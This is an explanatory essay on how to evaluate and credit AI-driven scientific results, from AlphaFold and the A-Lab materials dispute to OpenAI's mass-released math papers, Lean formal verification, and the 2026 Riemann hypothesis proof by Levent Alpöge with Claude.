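GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

P₁ is the percentage of the protein's amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström of their measured positions, and the others use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) A prediction that places 70, 90, 96 and 100 per cent of the amino acids within the four limits scores 89, the average of those percentages.

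In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, far above every other group's. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relatives to serve as models, its median was 87. John Moult, a founder of CASP, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. Andrei Lupas, one of the judges, had another reason to trust the results, because AlphaFold's prediction helped his laboratory work out a structure it had been unable to solve for about ten years.

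DeepMind announced "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". Moult said the problem was solved "in some sense". Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected on his blog that DeepMind had not solved protein folding. About a third of the predictions fell short of experimental accuracy, and many were too imprecise for designing drugs. The program also predicted only a protein's final shape, not how the protein folds into it.

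Nobody in this dispute doubted the scores, but Moult and Curry were using "solved" for different problems. Predicting the shape of a single protein chain was largely solved, while explaining how the chain folds was not. Both are called the protein-folding problem, so DeepMind's wording made it easy for readers to credit the company with more than the test had measured. The achievement still held up very well. DeepMind published its method and code in 2021, which let biologists test the system on their own proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

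### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders, had no outside examiners for its first announcement. Programs trained on published recipes propose how to make a compound, and robot arms mix the ingredients, heat them and put the product in an X-ray machine. Software then identifies the product and, if the recipe failed, suggests another.

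In November 2023 a team that included researchers from DeepMind reported in Nature that its autonomous lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, the lab performed 21 experiments a day. Chemists objected at once. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the products and concluded that none of them was new.

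Most of the problems concerned how the atoms were ordered. The lab took its targets from a database of calculated materials, which always assigns each element its own fixed places in the crystal. In a real crystal, two similar metals often share the same places at random. X-rays reflect from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so they can sometimes distinguish an ordered version from a disordered one. The predicted ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, should have produced an extra reflection at about 21 degrees. The lab's data lacked that reflection and matched a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years.

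Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms in 24 of the 36 materials that A-Lab had counted as full successes. In 18 of the 36, the structural model fitted the X-ray data very badly. Five of the lab's products were probably lead compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s. These compounds are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues wrote that people have lost and rediscovered the pigment many times, most recently at A-Lab.

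The critics' evidence was limited because they worked from data recovered from the published graphs, and they did not claim that their own fits were definitive. The A-Lab team reanalysed the original data by hand. In their *Author Correction* in Nature, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and a success rate of 63 per cent instead of 71. They wrote that by "new" they had only meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

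The two groups disagree less than they seem to. In the corrected text of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) count a synthesis as a success if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, making a known disordered compound is a success, and the robots did make most of their targets. But the headlines had been about new materials, and the critics were right on that point. The abstract no longer calls the compounds novel, although a one-line summary beneath it still describes them as "41 novel compounds".

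The team had chosen targets that were missing from the standard database of known crystal structures. This is a poor test of novelty because the database is incomplete and many of the missing compounds are disordered. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) describes the same mistake at Microsoft, whose program MatterGen proposed a "novel" compound that was already in its training data, described as disordered.

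### Answers that people already had

In February 2025, newspapers and websites reported that Google's "AI co-scientist", a system that proposes hypotheses for researchers to test, had "cracked" in two days a superbug problem that scientists had spent ten years on. The word "cracked" comes from Live Science's headline, *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

The test was sound, but the problem was narrower than the headlines implied. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. They can carry genes that help bacteria cause disease or resist drugs. A shell needs a tail to get its DNA into another cell. Tails usually fit only certain bacterial species, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in many. Experiments had shown the team that cf-PICIs reach so many species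 because their shells pick up tails from different viruses.

When Google offered its AI co-scientist to researchers at Imperial, they realised that checking its answer to an open question could take years. So they asked it a question whose answer they knew but had not published, according to the university's announcement (Levey, *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*). The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. Penadés, one of the researchers, asked Google whether it had access to his research, and Google said it did not.

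Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* (2025), a summary of one news report, stated that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else". That was true of the full hypothesis but not of its parts. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist, in an article reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2025). According to the article, the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team described how these elements steal viral tails. At the time, the researchers thought the tails had to come from a virus infecting the same cell, and they discovered only later that the shells can use tails floating outside it.

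Putting the parts together was still useful. Penadés said that other AI systems failed the same test, some of them even when he gave them the paper containing the answer. But comparing two days with ten years is misleading, because the system only proposed an idea, while the ten years included the experiments that showed it was right. Penadés and his colleagues said they would have needed those experiments anyway. The test was also very small, since it used only one question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that some of the system's other suggestions opened new lines of research, which may turn out to be better evidence than the match. Google published its research on the system in Nature in May 2026, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

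In October 2025, eight months after the superbug story, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil made a worse mistake when he posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them online. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

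Weil had relied on Bloom's list much as the A-Lab team had relied on its database. Nobody disputed that the solutions were correct, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought finding them showed a use for AI, since old results are easy to lose. New solutions soon followed. By January 2026 Bloom had moved several more problems to "solved" with some credit to AI, though some of that credit was again for finding earlier work (Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*).

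A month later, mathematicians ran a test called First Proof that avoided the difficulty. Leading experts set ten research problems they had solved but not published, so a model could not look up the answers. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Experts thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct, but they rejected one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. A good model's proof can look convincing and still be wrong, and in this case specialists had to read every line to find out.

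### Why success counts need their denominators

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than specialists could read quickly, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they considered normal for new mathematics.

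The release was an extraordinary achievement, but people exaggerated it. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström described it as 722 manuscripts "each solving" an important open problem. The manuscripts covered 372 problems, with about two manuscripts for each. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed complete solutions to only 63 per cent of the problems, or about 234, and had solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

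OpenAI also disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it made progress on about 9 per cent of them and fully solved about 6 per cent. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He was wrong about the overall rate, which can be calculated from the figure of 4,000, but right that OpenAI had explained little about its procedure. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, nobody can predict how the model would do on others. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent, and the difference may partly reflect the choice of problems.

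In its previous large release, in August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without success. A mathematical blog passed on a rumour that there were about 500. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, calculated that this would be a success rate of about 2 per cent. If the rumour was right and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost up to $100,000, including the failures.

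The number of attempts also affects how far to trust the successes. Suppose that a model writes a convincing but false proof for one in every hundred problems it can't solve. If its makers try 20 problems and it really solves ten, they should expect about 0.1 false proofs among their results. If they try 500 and it solves ten, they should expect about five, so about a third of the proofs they announce would be wrong. Nobody knows the rate for any of these models, and it can't be estimated from a list of successes alone.

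### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof greatly reduces this danger. OpenAI used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. The person writing a formal proof first states the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library, and then writes the proof in the same language. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems it has already checked.

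The kernel checks every step, even those that look obvious, and would normally reject a proof with a sign error like the one OpenAI found. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had come with Lean code. The kernel doesn't need to find or understand a proof, so a person or a machine can write it, and a non-expert can run the check. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of OpenAI's formal proofs and checking them himself without understanding any.

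Lean checks human proofs as strictly as machine proofs. In November 2026 about ninety volunteers with coding agents translated Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so Masullo had assumed what he set out to prove. Few journals could have refereed a paper of that length so thoroughly.

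Lean's acceptance of a proof guarantees, with a few exceptions, that the theorem follows from the axioms exactly as the code states it. The code may add an axiom that assumes too much, or mark a missing step with "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts. Lean can list both, so a careful reviewer will find them. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, may also have a bug, and Lean's developers found one in 2026. For important results, people can run a second, independent checker.

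Someone must also be able to run the code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, he writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog of his formal mathematics project, Xena.

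To check a machine's discovery about a material or a microbe, someone has to make the material again or grow the bacteria. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls checking AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for the people who fund and regulate science.

### What it leaves to people

Lean does not check whether the statement in the code is the one the paper claims to prove. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip is dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

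How hard this is to check depends on the theorem. OpenAI's most celebrated October result was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues saw "little room for rigging". Six weeks later Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis.

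Other statements need thousands of lines of definitions before anyone can check them. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that took human mathematicians many thousands of pages to prove. About 5,600 lines of code define its terms, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. He thought the completed proof was the best evidence that the definitions were right.

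Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the computer had checked it.

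OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on four-dimensional spheres also claim more than their Lean code proves. The smooth Poincaré conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. Lean accepted the proof of one exception, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers state that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim (GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)).

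People also have to check that a result gives proper credit to earlier work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in its August papers. The company replied that it took responsibility for the papers' correctness and was meeting the usual standards. Lean can settle whether a result is correct, but not whether a paper cites the right people.

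It also can't show whether a theorem matters. One of the October papers gives a method for computing the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, in time proportional to n·(log n)ᵃ for n data points, where a is slightly less than 1. The standard method has a = 1. If the two were otherwise equally fast, the new one would save less than one step in a billion on a billion data points. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). He still thought it foolish to complain about that, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them.

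Understanding a new proof takes people longer than running a checker on it. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to give less prestige to being first with a proof and more to digestion, which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". The formal code needs similar care. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists who support large-scale formalization, warned after the October release that rushing formalization would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

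## Who made the discovery, the machine or the people using it?

The proof checker Lean checks a proof without regard to who wrote it, so people can agree that a proof is correct and still argue about who deserves credit. When Kasparov suspected that people were choosing Deep Blue's moves, the program's logs helped to address his suspicion, because its human helpers had done nearly all their work before each game began. A mathematician may exchange ideas with an AI model for weeks, which can make it hard to tell afterwards who contributed what.

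### Five questions about credit

Mathematicians have traditionally given credit by putting names on a paper. David Holmes of Leiden University told *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column, that authorship used to combine many roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. A large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, "cannot fulfill all these roles," he said.

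Five questions separate the machine's role from that of its users well enough to compare one discovery with another: who chose the problem, who supplied the ideas, who decided what to try next and when to stop, who checked the result, and who can explain it.

The answers place a result on a scale. An *autonomous result*, for which people supplied the question but no technical guidance, is at one end. In an *AI-assisted result*, both people and an AI system contributed substantial ideas or direction. Checking or explaining a result doesn't change its place on the scale, since people can do both for a theorem they had no part in finding. This work still matters because somebody has to take responsibility for the result.

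### Adam, the robot scientist

Adam, a laboratory robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales, was one of the first machines whose makers reported that it had made discoveries by itself. Ross King and his colleagues (2009) described it in *The Automation of Science*.

Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes make the enzymes responsible. King's team gave Adam a logical model of the yeast's chemistry and a database of genes from other species. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled those making the same enzymes in other species, and proposed them as candidates. To test a candidate, it grew a strain of yeast without that gene, with and without chemicals connected to the reaction, and compared its growth with that of normal yeast.

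Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve new ones passed at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance. For one enzyme, the team confirmed Adam's conclusions by purifying the proteins that three of the genes make and testing them directly. Another six hypotheses turned out to be known already, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete. The A-Lab team later had the same problem with materials it had called novel.

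People chose the organism, the type of question and the method for answering it, and technicians kept the robot supplied. Within those limits, Adam picked the hypotheses and the experiments, so its findings count as autonomous results. King's team themselves raised the objection that the knowledge was already implicit in what they had given the machine. They conceded that the knowledge was modest, but thought it might settle a 50-year-old puzzle about one enzyme. Their defence is reasonable because Adam discovered something nobody knew, though people had fixed the form of all its hypotheses in advance.

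### "Believe in yourself"

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, gave a machine a much more open task. He told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed at that but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the line the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

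The argument, which Anthropic outlined in its announcement, combines earlier papers by several mathematicians. It combines the zeros into a single algebraic expression, in which zeros on the line produce positive parts and zeros off the line produce negative ones. An inequality then limits how small the positive part can be, using only two totals that mathematicians can work out from the primes. A simpler example shows how two totals can be enough. Suppose a list of numbers adds up to 8 and their squares add up to 10. Whatever the individual numbers are, at least 8²/10 = 6.4 of them must be positive, which means at least seven.

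Sumner contributed very little to the mathematics. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Most of his messages were variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". According to an appendix published by Anthropic, the whole conversation took 54 hours over three days. The coordinating copy did almost no mathematics. It wrote briefs for the others and usually told them to test their arguments on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false, because any argument that seemed to prove the hypothesis there too had to be wrong.

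The copy that made the main advance received its brief at 21:29 one evening and had written out a proof for one half of the zeros by 23:48. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, a transcript of the work, includes the copy's list of ways the proof might fail, which begins with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator replied, "my prior is that it's wrong".

Claude is the named author of the resulting paper, and the credit statement attributes the argument and its verification to Claude. According to the statement, Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", and two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, take responsibility for communicating the result. "Guided" is generous if most of Sumner's messages were encouragement. His persistence did matter, because the first attempt failed and he chose to spend another day and a half of computing on a second.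 But this was an autonomous result, because he gave no technical guidance and Claude chose the question it ended up answering.

People did more of the checking. Copies of Claude reviewed the proof and searched 54 papers to see whether the result was already known. Furman and Alpöge then studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof in Lean.

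Scientific American covered the result in Howlett's article *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, a headline for readers who might confuse the result with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had not claimed to have solved the hypothesis, and had written that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Howlett that the new result seemed to contain a real new idea, but that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0 per cent of the total, just as perfect squares make up 0 per cent of the whole numbers.

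### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Two groups disagreed publicly about the origin of an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that blow-up can occur if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

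Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge. Their collaboration was private, although Alpöge worked for Anthropic. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August they proved blow-up, again with a smooth force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces. He compared the moment to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, because a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month.

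According to Buckmaster, OpenAI's researchers first told him that their model had received only the statement of the problem, and told Alpöge that there had been very little human input. During a call on 6 September, he learned that a whole team had been involved, had set the model easier problems first, and had started after hearing about his and Alpöge's progress. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer. He also says that OpenAI proposed that he write the paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result as sole author, without Alpöge, and that he declined. He has not accused the company of using their work, but he found its choice of a smooth force suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route.

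*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account at length, and that account agrees about the rumour. The company heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its model to work on all those still open. It had a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours, and formalizing it in Lean took 17 more. OpenAI says it then offered a simultaneous release that would recognize Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority, because it believed they had solved the same problem. It denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before publication. It says it "cannot rule out" that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

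The smooth force is weak evidence of copying because the official statement of the prize problem allows for one, so anyone working through the options would come to it. According to OpenAI's description, summarised in Shepherd's *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026), groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. A search that wide could have found the route without copying. OpenAI also points out that the two sides proved different things about the Euler equations, since its own result needs no outside force. But OpenAI has not settled the question about training data, and only it has the records that could.

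Buckmaster's other complaint has more support. Shepherd's summary describes agents feeding an intermediate result on the Euler equations back into the search, and Codex passing insights from one group to another. This involved much more than handing a model a problem and waiting. The rumour also helped, because a team that believes a problem is solvable will spend more on it. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the model produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of them, or about $6.5 million. On the available evidence, the proof belongs near the autonomous end of the scale, but people organized the search, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much they steered it.

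Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, but it received little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean than people had ever written. He did not publish a paper explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

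*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. According to the note's timeline, the work began on 6 October from one of the results that OpenAI, a rival company, published that day, and ended just under six weeks later, on 16 November.

Alpöge writes that he had Claude working on a combination of two ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler version of the problem, and then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". After that, he says, Claude began to leave him in awe and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

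He gives one example for mathematicians. An analogue of the Riemann hypothesis has long been a theorem in a simpler number system, and Sergei Stepanov found a proof of it that constructs a function with repeated zeros. Repeated zeros let one function of limited size control many points at once, but finding them normally involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link playing the part of a repeated zero. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and says there were tens of such moments.

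The checks began within hours, and by the afternoon of 20 November Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that an independent checker accepted all of it in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped to test a proof that it had helped to write. Claude started the checking programs and collected their output, but the programs themselves determined whether the proof was valid, which limits the circularity.

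A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined long before. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

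Alpöge's note said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, and commentators, including Häggström, repeated the number. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 23 November Alpöge admitted the number was a "joke" and that the true figure was about 60,000. He also guessed that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary. On 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half of one per cent of the length of the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

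Explaining the proof will take longer. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline in Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge agreed that he could not have produced anything readable.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. Requiring authors to understand their proofs before releasing them made sense when a proof could not exist unless somebody understood it, but now it would mean withholding a correct proof of the most famous problem in mathematics from the people best placed to understand it.

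### Masullo's manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo with a claimed proof of a broader version of the hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as "all human, with no AI". Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been checking it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". They had meant to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft, but published it early because of Alpöge's proof.

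Masullo had worked on the problem for 12 years. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains that he tried to take a formula the French mathematician Alain Connes had established for finitely many primes and extend it to all primes. He then counted the zeros in a way that registered only those within a narrow strip around the line. If he could make the strip as narrow as he liked, there would be no zeros off the line.

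As of early December 2026 the draft is not a proof, although some of its ideas may still be useful. *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026) reports that someone using AI found an error within eight hours, and Vakil acknowledged that the reported problems would have to be resolved (IANS, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that by 25 November Masullo himself was saying the manuscript was far from ready. Then the volunteers who translated it into Lean found that the argument was circular.

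A leading expert had missed in months of reading what computers and volunteers found in days. Calling this a scandal would be unfair, because Vakil had presented the manuscript as a draft and asked people to check it. But the episode weakens Conrad's objection to Alpöge, because Lean turned out to be a more reliable test of a proof than an expert's understanding.

### Did AI do it alone?

Gary Marcus complained that many people on social media thought AI had solved the Riemann Hypothesis by itself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026), he argued that the proof had required "extensive human guidance" from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it alone.

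Alpöge's own account supports the first claim: he says he chose the problem, picked the ideas to combine and found the setting where they worked. Quanta Magazine also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding the machine. The result is AI-assisted under the definitions above.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the ideas | Who steered |
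|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's yeast genes (2009) | People | Adam, within a model that people built | Adam |
| Bound on the zeta zeros (August 2026) | Sumner set the hypothesis; Claude turned to the bound | Claude, using published work | Claude, with encouragement |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (September 2026) | OpenAI's staff | The model; any debt to Buckmaster and Alpöge is in dispute | The model and OpenAI's staff, in unknown shares |
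| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude, starting from an OpenAI result | Alpöge, with Claude ahead of him near the end |

Marcus's description fits the beginning of the work better than the end. He wrote that a brilliant mathematician "drove" the process, but Alpöge says that he fell behind near the end and that Claude supplied some of the decisive ideas. Marcus also wrote, two days after the proof's release, that nobody had yet drawn new techniques from it. That was true, but it is weak evidence that the proof contains none.

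Alpöge's statement is not neutral evidence either, because he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. But a mathematician who has just proved the Riemann hypothesis also has a strong personal interest in claiming the credit, and he gave much of it away. The journalist Singal (2026) wrote in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Alpöge "gave more credit to the robot". His account is also specific enough for others to test once they understand the proof, provided Anthropic publishes the record of his sessions as it did for the August result.

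It is harder to judge whether AI could have done it alone. Two earlier attempts had little or no mathematical help. Sumner's in August produced a different theorem, and OpenAI's in September covered every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, but solved only Navier–Stokes. Both failures support Marcus's view, but they came before the October result from which Alpöge started, and models improved quickly that autumn. They are good evidence that Alpöge made a difference in 2026, but a poor guide to what a model could do alone in 2027.

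Alpöge also had advantages that few mathematicians share. Persiflage supposes that Alpöge's success reflects both skill with AI systems and access to better models and more computing power, but does not know how much each contributed. Borrowing an analogy from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to a reader in an infinite library who finds a book containing the proof. When a commenter objected, he agreed that the image wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and added that he did not know how to judge the achievement. His uncertainty seems right. The library image suits Sumner's result better, since Sumner started the search without knowing where to look, while Alpöge chose where to search.

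### What the headlines credited

Some news outlets credited AI in general. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), named neither Alpöge nor Claude, and Landymore's called the result "the AI proof". Euronews' French edition described Claude as helping to solve the problem, while its Spanish edition described Claude as solving it.

Other accounts named a person. Williams (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, was titled *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and Marcus's title put Alpöge first and Claude second. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated "him". These headlines are closer to the truth than "AI cracked it", but one that leaves out Claude is also incomplete. Mowshowitz's headline, which names both, is probably the most accurate.

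Masullo's draft gave reporters a human to set against the AI, and several described the story as a contest. IANS called it a "rare contest" between an AI-assisted approach and human reasoning. 大皖新闻's headline translates as "AI six weeks, humans twelve years", implying that both sides had finished. APPSO's headline says that neither humans nor AI won. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) was more careful, reporting that "another mathematician" might have proved the hypothesis, which treats Alpöge as a mathematician too. Persiflage called the battle between humans and machines a false dichotomy and blamed Vakil's post for creating it. There were mathematicians on both sides, and the volunteers who tested Masullo's proof used AI.

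The wording matters because it changes how people assign responsibility. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* after Christie's sold a portrait for more than $430,000. A group of French artists had made the portrait with a neural network, but much of the publicity presented the AI as the artist. The researchers found that people who saw AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently. In a later experiment, participants who read about an AI system described as an agent, rather than as a tool, assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system.

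The experiment used stories about art and asked for people's immediate judgements, so it can't show how mathematicians will treat Alpöge. But if the effect carries over, people who read "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" will give Alpöge less credit and Anthropic, which built Claude, more. If the proof had been wrong, the same wording would have led them to blame Anthropic rather than Alpöge, who released it.

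### Who signs, and who profits

AI companies sign their results in different ways. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has signed the results it has posted since May 2026 as "OpenAI", with no human names. A spokesperson said one such paper was the work of everyone at the company. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

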